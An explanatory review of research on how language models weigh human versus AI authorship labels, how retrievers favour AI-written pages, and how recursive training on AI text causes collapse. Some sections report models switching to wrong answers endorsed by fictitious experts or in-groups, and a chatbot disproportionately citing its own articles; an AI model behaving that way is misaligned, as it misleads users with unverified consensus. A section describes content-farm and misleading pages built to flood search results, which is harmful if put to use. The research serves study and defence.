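One exercise prohibited the letter "e", a rule that any person can check. Wright's translation obeys it, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time under true labels and 64% of the time when it was labeled as a person's work. Among people, the share fell from 39% to 18%. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 judgments. Language models are also bad at spotting individual letters, because they process text as tokens. They may therefore have relied on the label because they couldn't check the rule reliably,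 not because they checked it and ignored the result.

### Judging opinions and arguments

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found much smaller shifts. They had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, including lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models then rated how much they agreed with each statement, shown either with no author or with one of nine attributions. Crediting a statement to "an LLM" lowered average agreement by 0.85% for Mistral, 0.53% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34% for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6% for o3-mini.

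Part of these small shifts came from naming any author at all. Mistral, DeepSeek and Grok also agreed slightly less with statements attributed to "a person" than with unattributed ones. For o3-mini, attributing a statement to "a person" raised agreement by 0.67%, almost exactly as much as attributing it to an LLM did.

The scale may hide some of the effect, because average agreement without labels was mostly around 95%. If agreement were a probability, which it isn't, a drop from 95% to 94.2% would cut the odds by roughly 15%, from 19:1 to about 16:1. The cut in the ibuprofen example was 50%.

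The models did respond to some labels. When the supposed author was "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6% overall and by 24% on politics and international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% for "a person from China". Its stated reason was that such a person would be expected to support China's official position. Labelling the author as an unnamed language model may have had little effect because that label suggests no particular view on Taiwan or lockdowns.

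Labels also made little difference when models judged whether an argument was logical. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed news comments to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. The labels credited a person, an AI, a person with AI help or an AI with human help, and some comments had no label. People and models rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5.

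The labels had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, but no two labels led to significantly different ratings once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Ratings differed far more between models. On comments without a fallacy, for example, Gemini's average rating was 3.59 and Claude's was 2.85.

People gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the label credited a person, 2.53 when it credited an AI, and 2.40 when there was no label. The human label made them more lenient, while the AI label hardly changed their ratings, so the gap between the two labels reflects a bonus for humans rather than a penalty for AI. Experiments that compare only two labelled texts, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues, can't distinguish between these explanations because they have no unlabelled text for comparison.

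### Following someone else's answer

A label could matter more when a model sees only an answer, with no argument to judge. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and added a line reporting how others had answered. They attributed the same unanimous answer, such as "no", to nine domain experts in one version and to nine friends or nine LLMs in others. They made the reported answer wrong half the time for each group.

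The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had endorsed it. The models got some questions wrong even without advice, so the no-advice column gives the range across all four.

| Questions | No advice | Nine LLMs | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
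| Moral judgment (ETHICS) | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

The experts differ from the LLMs in expertise as well as in being human, so these figures may reflect a preference for expertise rather than for humans. Models followed nine friends, who are also human, about as often as nine LLMs, with a gap of at most two points.

The difference between experts and friends was even clearer when one human and one LLM disagreed. Models rarely changed their original answer. When they did, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question, but towards the friend only 28% to 40%. The experiment had no AI expert, so it can't show how much of the experts' influence came from their being human.

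Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compared the effects of human and AI labels without mentioning expertise. They tested 12 open models, each only on questions it had already answered correctly on its own. The model then saw seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. In some versions, the prompt labelled the model as an AI assistant and the others as AI assistants or as humans. In other versions, it divided everyone into a blue group and a green group without explaining the colours. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer.

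| Who gave the wrong answer | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

When models answered without reasoning, they followed participants labelled as AI assistants more than unlabelled ones. They followed participants labelled as human slightly less than unlabelled ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Models may also have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, which would explain why the human label changed so little. When models reasoned before answering, neither label had a significant effect.

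Colour groups had a larger effect than the distinction between AI and humans. Models that answered immediately followed their own colour group about four times as often as the other, a gap of 12 points. The gap between AI assistants and humans was under 6 points. This suggests that models were partly responding to being in the same group, rather than to anything they had learned about how accurate AI is.

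Having one human give the right answer did not make models less likely to follow mistaken AI assistants. Models followed the assistants 20.0% of the time when the group was one correct human and six mistaken assistants, compared with 17.4% when all seven participants were mistaken assistants.

### What could explain the differences

The results only partly support the explanation that models rely on labels in matters of taste but not in matters of fact or logic. Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted strongly to labels on literary passages and hardly at all to labels on fallacious comments. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from something about the task. But labels naming an LLM barely changed agreement with contested political statements, which are also partly a matter of judgment. The expert label also had a large effect on reading questions, even though the model could find the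 answer in the passage.

The literary explanations also don't fully fit the idea that labels have more effect on matters of opinion. When a model discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule, such as a metre, under both sets of labels, swapping the labels changed which passage it favoured on that point in 30% of cases. For clarity, which is more a matter of opinion, the figure was 9%.

The way the researchers asked the question may matter as much as its subject. Haverals and Martin made models choose between two passages that were almost equally popular without labels, while Nahar and colleagues had them rate one comment at a time. A slight preference can flip many close choices. Suppose a model scores passages on a five-point scale, and the gap between its scores for the two passages in a pair follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a point. If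 an AI label lowers a passage's score by 0.2 points relative to its rival, the AI passage will win about 34% of comparisons under true labels and 66% under swapped ones. This invented example reproduces nearly the whole shift in the literary experiment with an effect that would look minor in a table of average ratings. None of these five experiments tested the idea by having the same models both rate and compare the same texts.

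Expertise matters, at least when a model sees only an answer. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were described as having passed a safety evaluation and 6.2% of the time when they were described as not having passed, although the prompt offered no proof. In literary judgments, however, models still favoured "a human" over "an award-winning AI". A better test would compare labels for an expert person, an ordinary person, an expert AI system and an ordinary AI system.

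Reasoning has the most direct support, because Soffer and colleagues ran the same models on the same questions with and without it. Reasoning shrank the gap between AI and human majorities from 5.6 points to 0.7. But models that reason can still react to labels. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, was among the 13 models that favoured passages with a human label, and DeepSeek Reasoner reacted most strongly to authors from China. Soffer and colleagues warn that companies often limit reasoning to save money, which could bring the effects back.

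Haverals and Martin suggest that training teaches models to defer to humans. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and the web contains a lot of criticism of AI writing, so a model may learn to associate the word "AI" with poor quality. Their experiment did not test this explanation, for example by comparing models before and after such training. A general deference to humans is also hard to reconcile with how Llama 3.3 70B behaved. It favoured literary passages labelled as human, but on reading questions, a wrong answer attributed to friends influenced it less than the same answer attributed to other LLMs.

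None of the five experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, and the same model can react differently from one task to another. So the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would treat a web page labelled as AI text.

### Whether the reactions are mistakes

A discount is calibrated if it matches how much less reliable the source is. These experiments can't measure that directly, because the researchers made the labels uninformative on purpose. Outside the experiment, an expert's answer is usually better evidence than a friend's, and the models had no information showing that this was untrue in the test.

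If each of the nine experts were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong about one time in a billion. In the experiment, they were wrong half the time. A model that fully believed the prompt should have followed them almost always, so following their wrong answers 36.5% of the time could be too little deference. But anyone can type that nine experts agree, and a model has good reason to be cautious about a report it can't verify.

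The results for Llama 3.3 70B allow a rough comparison with the likelihood ratios used earlier. Bajaj and Tiganj measured the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" before it answered. On the reading questions, attributing a wrong answer to nine LLMs typically multiplied the model's odds on that answer by about 40, compared with about 10 for nine friends and about 2,900 for nine experts.

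Without advice, the tested models were right on about 89% of these questions, so an answer from one such model has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 ÷ 0.11, or about 8. Nine copies of that model would still have a combined ratio of only 8, while two fully independent models would have one of about 65. Llama's multiplier of 40 is between these, so it gave the nine LLMs slightly less weight than two independent ones. That is reasonable, since Kim and colleagues found that models often share their mistakes. But Llama probably did not get there by considering independence, since it gave nine friends even less weight, and friends are less likely than language models to share a source of error. The probability of printing "yes" is also only a rough measure of what a model believes.

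Some of the shifts are clearly mistakes. Being in a blue or green group has no bearing on whether someone can answer a science question, and a label can't change how many times the letter "e" appears in a passage. In another literary comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash praised an AI poem for following the 5-7-5 syllable pattern of a haiku when the label credited it to a person. The poem had four lines and didn't follow the pattern, though Queneau's poem did in Wright's translation.

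It is harder to say whether models should follow seven AI assistants more than seven humans. AI assistants may well be more accurate than randomly chosen people on college-level science, which would justify giving them more weight, but their mistakes are also more likely to overlap with the model's own, which would justify less. Soffer and colleagues scripted all the answers, so they have no data on real participants' accuracy that could settle the question.

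Ignoring the label isn't always right either. It was right for the fallacious comments because the whole argument was on the page, and the author's identity had no bearing on its logic. But a chatbot would be wrong to ignore an informative label on a claim it can't check, such as an unexplained drug warning.

To test calibration, researchers would need sources that differ in reliability and a model that can learn the difference. They could show a model past answers in which sources labelled human were right 80% of the time and sources labelled AI 67%. On new yes-or-no questions, a calibrated model would multiply its odds that an answer is correct by about 4 if a human source gave that answer and by about 2 if an AI source did, provided that the source's errors were independent of the model's own. If the researchers then swapped the two accuracy rates, the weights should swap too. A model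 that kept favouring the same label would be relying on prejudice rather than evidence. Bajaj and Tiganj recommend experiments in which models can learn how reliable each source is, and Nahar and colleagues propose testing labels that contain useful information.

Soffer and colleagues point out that developers' published guidance covers which agents' instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight it should give another AI's answer when that answer differs from its own. They can't tell whether developers train models to favour other AI systems, train them not to, or don't train for this.

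## AI text in search and retrieval

A chatbot that searches the web reads only the few pages its search tool ranks highest. If the tool favours AI text, that text gets extra weight before the chatbot reads it, which is the opposite of a discount. Researchers first reported this bias in 2023 and have since traced much of it to how developers train search models. Two studies from 2026 simulate what happens as AI pages accumulate in search results.

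### How a search model scores a page

Older search tools match words. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a page higher if it repeats the words in the question, and a rare word such as "ibuprofen" counts for more than a common one such as "safe".

Many newer tools use a dense retriever, a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. To score a page, the retriever multiplies each number in the question's embedding by the corresponding number in the page's embedding and adds up the products.

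A made-up example, using embeddings of two numbers instead of hundreds, shows how style can affect the score. The first number measures how well a text fits the subject of drug interactions, and the second measures how polished it is. The question has the embedding (1, 0.1), a hospital leaflet has (0.8, 0.2), and an AI rewrite of the leaflet has (0.8, 0.6).

- Leaflet: (1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.82
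- Rewrite: (1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

The rewrite scores slightly higher than the leaflet, although both contain the same advice. Only the order matters, so if the chatbot has room for one more page, it gets the rewrite and not the leaflet. Some systems also have a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top pages and reorders them.

### Where source bias comes from

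Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite scientific abstracts from the SciFact dataset and Wikipedia passages from the Natural Questions dataset without changing the meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the human originals and ran searches. On the abstracts, a dense retriever called Contriever ranked the relevant AI version first for 31% of queries and the human version first for 24%. For one re-ranker, the figures were 40% and 20%. BM25 ranked the human version first more often, 27% to 21%, but not when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. In a blind check of 50 pairs from each dataset, the researchers and their colleagues judged nearly every pair equally relevant, so the rewrites were not simply better answers.

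One explanation for source bias was that AI text is more predictable than human text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers overrate documents with low perplexity, meaning those whose words a language model can easily predict. If predictability fully explained source bias, the bias would be hard to avoid, because language models write by choosing likely words.

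However, the retrievers in the 2023 tests had also all been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, therefore compared retrievers before and after this training. They also trained retrievers on each test collection, using either the human text or the AI rewrites. The table shows how often Contriever put each version first.

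| Contriever's training | SciFact: human | SciFact: AI | Natural Questions: human | Natural Questions: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human text from the same collection | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| AI rewrites of the same collection | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Contriever favoured human text until it was trained on MS MARCO. Training it on human text from Natural Questions made it favour human text heavily, while training it on AI rewrites of that text made it favour AI text.

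Contriever provides the best evidence in the study, because the results for the other three retrievers are less clear. After training on MS MARCO, the four retrievers favoured AI text in seven of eight tests, but in three of the eight the preference had been stronger before training. Training also made the other three retrievers worse at finding relevant text. One of them ranked a relevant abstract first for 47% of SciFact queries before training and 9% afterwards.

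Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation. If it were right, a retriever would usually give the higher score to the version that is more predictable to it. This happened about half the time, as it would by chance.

A larger study from April 2026, Huang, Bi and colleagues' *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, supports the link with training and suggests that relevance labels can create the preference. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers whose training centred on relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, though a few of the 70 differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results. The researchers also took three retrievers trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO, a labelled dataset. All three shifted towards AI text.

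Huang and colleagues trace the shift to the labelled data. The passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection and to use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to separate relevant passages from others can use these features as a shortcut, and then rank AI text higher because it has them.

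Neither feature alone explains much of the bias. Across about 58 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's score was never stronger than −0.033, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The evidence that training causes much of the bias is good, but researchers still don't know exactly which features of AI text the retrievers respond to.

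### How much AI text chatbots cite

These experiments used public retrievers, and AI companies say little about how their own search tools rank pages, but researchers can still look at the pages a chatbot cites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the readable cited pages as AI text. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Those four figures are somewhat low because pages the researchers couldn't read count as non-AI text. The detector also missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

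*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. It found that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were AI text, up from 38.9% in January. Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, a marketing firm that tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions each study used. Druck and Smith mostly asked for comparisons of products, businesses and other named things, which attract a lot of marketing pages. The June share was 45.8% for these questions and 27.5% for more general advice. The questions in the other study often led to official sources, and government sites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited sites. A user who asks ChatGPT about a vaccine may therefore get far less AI text than one who asks for the best running shoes. The studies also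 used different detectors, and Druck and Smith counted every page that theirs labelled a mixture of human and AI writing.

### When AI pages crowd the results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company NAVER tested how a growing supply of AI pages affects answers. They used Google to find ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, then added AI pages one at a time until two-thirds of the pages were AI text. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, wrote all the AI pages.

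In one scenario, the model imitated a content farm by merging several of the Google pages into an article full of search keywords. In the other, it wrote clickbait without seeing the Google pages, then replaced facts with plausible false ones. A larger model judged 67% of the content-farm pages, 52% of the Google pages and 38% of the clickbait pages correct.

The researchers ranked the pages with either BM25 or a language model, and a chatbot answered using the top ten. The table shows the results once two-thirds of the pages were AI text.

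| AI pages added | Ranked by | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Content farm | Language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

A ranking that ignored authorship and quality would have filled about 67% of the top ten with AI pages. Both methods favoured the content farm's pages. BM25 had tended to rank human text higher in the 2023 experiment, but here the AI pages contained rare keywords from the Google pages, which raise a page's BM25 score. Replacing dense retrievers with keyword search would therefore not protect a chatbot from pages written to rank well.

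The two methods differed much more on the misleading pages. BM25 let some into the top ten, while the language model kept almost all of them out. False claims can't be the only reason, since 38% of those pages were correct. The model may have excluded pages for their clickbait style or poor fit with the question, in which case a more careful attacker could still get pages into the top ten.

Answers became slightly less accurate when BM25 retrieved misleading pages, even though the chatbot rarely cited them. These pages may have displaced more useful ones. With 1,000 questions, though, a change of two or three points could be partly due to chance.

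The content-farm results count against discounting AI text by default. The content-farm pages were correct more often than the Google pages, so marking them down would have moved less accurate pages up the rankings. But they were all made from the same ten Google pages, so the eight that appeared in the top ten were not eight independent sources.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith studied a narrower loop, in which people publish a model's answers as articles and the model later finds them. Each simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In every round:

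1. The model answered the question ten times from the pages in its context.
2. It expanded one or more of the answers into online articles without changing their substance.
3. The researchers put these articles among the pages for the next round.

This loop had three versions. "Replace All" swapped every page for a self-written article in each round, for 10 rounds. "Replace One" swapped a single page per round, for 20 rounds. "Search", the most realistic version, kept all the original pages, added one article per round for up to 30 rounds, and used a search tool to pick the ten most relevant passages.

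The questions had no single right answer. Most asked for a list, such as the best Twitch streamers, and the rest asked for advice. Druck and Smith counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. They counted an advice question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged the answers in every sampled pair to be paraphrases of each other.

By this definition, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%) collapsed. About 8% already met the definition in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles. In a control without self-written articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict. Collapse was common in all three versions. With GPT-5.2 Chat, 88% of list questions collapsed under both Replace All and Replace One, and 77% under Search. Under Replace One, 80% collapsed with Gemini 3 Pro and 92% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

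When one of the five to ten pages given to GPT-5.2 Chat was an article it had written, the share of collapsed list questions rose from 3% to 23%. Replacing every page raised it only to 29%.

Chance partly determined what survived. The researchers ran the Twitch question nine times and ended up with different lists of streamers. In a run about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none by the tenth round.

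The simulations probably exaggerate how quickly this could happen on the real web. Nobody else published anything new during a run, and every added article addressed the exact question the model would face next. In two of the three versions, the articles also didn't have to compete for a place in the search results. Druck and Smith say they have not shown that collapse is already happening.

### Whether models favour their own text

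Self-preference could explain why one article matters so much. Druck and Smith tested this by checking which pages GPT-5.2 Chat cited in the second round of Replace One. It cited 7.4% of the original pages that the detector classed as human, 9.4% of those classed as AI, and 38.9% of its own articles.

The model's articles might have been better than the originals, so GPT-5.2 scored every page on eight qualities, including accuracy and directness in answering the question. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own and 13.3% of the originals. After adjustment for all eight scores, being written by the model itself raised a page's citation rate by 26 percentage points, while AI authorship alone made no detectable difference.

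That is strong evidence that something about the self-written articles attracts citations, but it may not be the model's style. Each article expanded an answer the model had just given to the same question, so the model may have cited the article because it agreed with the content. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Druck and Smith suggest having one model read another's articles, which would help.

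Earlier work suggests that agreement and directness, rather than style, explain models' preference for AI text. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of passages that both answered a question correctly. When the AI passages were paraphrases of human ones, neither model showed much preference for its own. But when GPT-3.5 wrote passages directly from the question and its answer, it chose them over the alternative 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another. Llama 2 showed no consistent preference for passages written this way.

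Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, papers and films. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. The models shared this preference, and having written the text itself raised a model's preference by only about 2 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and asks readers to bear that in mind.

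Self-preference is better documented when models grade answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models scored their own answers higher than reference judgments did, and that the gap was smaller for larger models. Żatuchin's review describes the effect as real but small and inconsistent. In one set of 20 judge models, eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

The effect also seems to weaken when quality can be tested objectively. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models corrections that a program had confirmed were improvements. Models that had written the draft were not clearly more reluctant to accept a correction than fresh copies that hadn't, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

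### Lost variety and lost accuracy

Less varied answers are not necessarily less accurate. When a question has one right answer, users should want every answer to be the same, provided it is right. In the content-farm scenario, AI pages took over the results while accuracy stayed about the same. Druck and Smith didn't measure accuracy, because they left out factual questions.

When a chatbot draws on its own published answers, its errors can become harder to notice even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives the right dose of a drug in 80% of its answers and the same wrong dose in the rest. Someone then publishes one of its answers at random, and the chatbot repeats that article from then on. Across many such drugs, it is still right 80% of the time. Before publication, a user who asked ten times would have seen both doses about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰) and known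 to check. Afterwards, all ten answers would agree, even for the one drug in five where they are wrong.

A model's answers become less accurate when it favors false pages over correct ones. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a correct passage written by a human and a false one that the model had written, and it relied on the correct one about 70% of the time. Its existing knowledge seems to have helped, since in a wider set of pairs it picked the correct passage only about 59% of the time when it had failed the question on all five unaided attempts. People most need a search tool for questions the model can't answer unaided.

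### What search tools could do

A penalty on all AI text would reduce its share of the results, and would improve accuracy if most of that text were like the misleading pages. It would have lowered accuracy in the content-farm scenario. The penalty also depends on a detector, and one missed article can be enough to narrow the answers. If five self-written articles are online, a detector that catches 90% of AI text has a 41% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Neither collapse study tested such a penalty. Labelling pages as human or AI-written for the chatbot might act as a milder penalty, since *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models given such labels could lean towards citing the human documents.

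Removing a search model's bias is a more limited step, and researchers have tested it more than any other remedy. The aim is that a leaflet and its faithful rewrite should get the same score. Dai and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training objective that penalises a retriever for favouring AI versions. Huang and colleagues tried two other methods:

- They changed the passages that a retriever learns to reject, using only passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions. Both sides of the comparison then had a similar style. The average preference for AI text was about three-quarters smaller than with standard training, but the retriever became worse at ranking relevant pages.
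- They found the average difference between the embeddings of AI and human versions, and removed that component from every page's embedding. In the two-number example, this would delete the number for polish and leave both pages on 0.80. Across five retrievers, it cut the preference for AI text by between 33% and 90%, with no retraining.

Neither method would stop a content farm from stuffing pages with keywords. They also wouldn't have prevented collapse in Replace One, where the researchers put the articles straight into the model's context.

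If self-written articles cause the collapse, a company could exclude its own model's output from its search results. The control run suggests perfect exclusion would work, at least in the simulation, but nobody has tested a realistic version. The company could filter out text that carries its own watermark, although rewriting can remove the watermark. The filter would also miss an article that a person wrote after asking the chatbot what to say, and it would exclude useful text, such as the model's translation of a Finnish hospital's advice.

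Grouping pages with a common origin would deal with repetition directly. If a search tool detected that eight content-farm articles drew on the same Google pages, it could show the best of those originals and use the remaining results for pages with new information. Grouping would not by itself limit the influence of a single self-written article, which would form its own group. Druck and Smith list filtering out near-duplicates as a possible remedy but have not tested it.

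The last option is to require varied sources. Indirect evidence supports this, since list questions whose first answers named more things were less likely to collapse, but the correlation was modest (−0.34) and doesn't show that adding variety would prevent collapse. Variety can also do harm if a search tool looks for different conclusions. When every competent source warns against taking ibuprofen with a certain drug, such a tool would have to find a page that denies the risk. Looking for different evidence is better, such as a clinical trial and a regulator's safety reports, even if both lead to the same warning.

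## What repeated training on AI text does to a model

An AI-written page that a chatbot retrieves affects one answer, but training on the page changes a model's weights, and that model then writes pages that later models may learn from. Repeated over many generations of models, this can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy. Researchers agree that model collapse happens under some conditions, but disagree about how closely those conditions resemble the way developers train real models.

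### How a model loses rare information

Suppose 1% of the pages about a drug mention a rare side effect, and a model learns about the drug from a random sample of 100 pages. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A model fitted only to that sample gives the side effect a probability of zero, so it never writes about it. If the next model learns only from this model's text, it cannot recover the information.

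A side effect that survives the first round may drift to 2% or 3% of pages and still disappear later. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a fixed sample size, only one item eventually remains. An item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the side effect, which started on 1% of pages, has a 1% chance of ending up on every page and a 99% chance of vanishing.

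A larger sample is less likely to miss common information, but it can still miss the rarest. With 1,000 pages, the chance of missing the side effect drops to about 1 in 23,000, but anything found on only one page in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent. That chance is about the same in a training set of any size for anything the set would contain once on average.

Repeated fitting also reduces variety in numerical data. Suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the last fitted normal distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which is always slightly smaller than the average squared distance from the true mean. With 100 numbers, the fitted variance is on average 99% of the true variance. The expected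 variance therefore falls by 1% a generation, to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks towards zero. The average variance across many runs stays at its starting value, but only because the variance grows a lot in a few of them. In a typical run, it falls to about 36% of that value after 100 generations.

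This kind of loss is very slow when samples are large. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37%. Other errors don't shrink as the data grows, because a model may be too simple to match the data or its training may favour a slightly wrong fit. Xie and Hu (2026) add in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that developers often set models to prefer likely words, which removes rare ones from the text that the next generation learns from.

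### The study that made collapse famous

In a July 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues first fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real Wikipedia articles. This improved its perplexity, roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each token, from 115 to 34.

They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the process in two versions:

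- With none of the original articles kept, later generations got worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity.
- With a random 10% of the original articles added back in each generation, there was "only minor degradation".

The models in the first version were still better at the task than OPT-125m had been before fine-tuning. But some of their text became absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

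The researchers warn in the abstract that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects". The mathematical results behind this warning assume that each generation learns only from the one before it. The 10% experiment suggests that a modest amount of original text prevents most of the damage, at least over a few generations. The researchers' use of beam search may also have sped up the damage, because it looks for highly probable continuations and so avoids unusual ones. They conclude that developers need to preserve access to human text and share information about where web text came from.

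### Replacing old data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned the assumption that new data replaces old, arguing that data on the web accumulates. They compared the two cases in a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. Each generation of the model fits the weights to its training examples, then labels a new batch of examples with its own predictions plus random noise. The next generation trains on that batch.

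If each batch replaces the last one, every generation inherits all the earlier error and adds as much again:

error at generation n = n × first-generation error

If developers keep every batch, the nth one makes up only 1/n of the data. Its noise then shifts the fitted weights by only 1/n as much, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/n²:

error at generation n = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × first-generation error

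This sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. That limit depends on keeping the old data as well as having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. In that case the error keeps rising, though slowly. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
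|---|---|---|---|
| New batch replaces old | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, growing steadily | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Latest model's output only, doubling each time | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| New batch added to old | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The doubling row comes from applying the same arithmetic to faster growth (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …). The result agrees with *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats collapse as a random walk and finds that growing the data fast enough can prevent it. If the fitting method is biased, the data has to grow even faster.

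Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with the previous model's output made every model worse over the generations. Adding the output to the stories kept the models as good as before or made them slightly better. The original stories were themselves AI text, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the protection came from keeping a fixed, good source rather than from human authorship. Image models' error still rose slowly when all the data was kept, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

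Even if the error has a limit, the added data may not be useful. In the linear model, the first generation has the lowest error, so a developer who kept retraining as the data accumulated would end up with 64% more error than one who stopped after training on the real data.

In practice people also keep writing. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study a learner that receives a new batch each round, part real and part written by its own latest version, and can't tell which examples are which. When the learner is estimating an average, its squared error depends on the AI share:

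- Up to one half, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, as it would with purely real data, though it can be several times larger.
- Above one half, it falls more slowly. At an AI share of 75%, it falls only as 1/√t, so 100 rounds reduce it about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.
- At 100%, it stops falling, and the limit of π²/6 reappears.

When a large enough share of the training data is AI-generated, giving extra weight to the first round's data works better than weighting everything equally. This resembles a discount on AI text, but it requires knowing only the date of each example, not its author. On a simple classification task, standard training can stop improving once the AI share passes one half. Amin and colleagues prove that other algorithms can learn the right answer at any share below 100%, but they ignore how much computation those algorithms need.

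### When a small share of bad data stops progress

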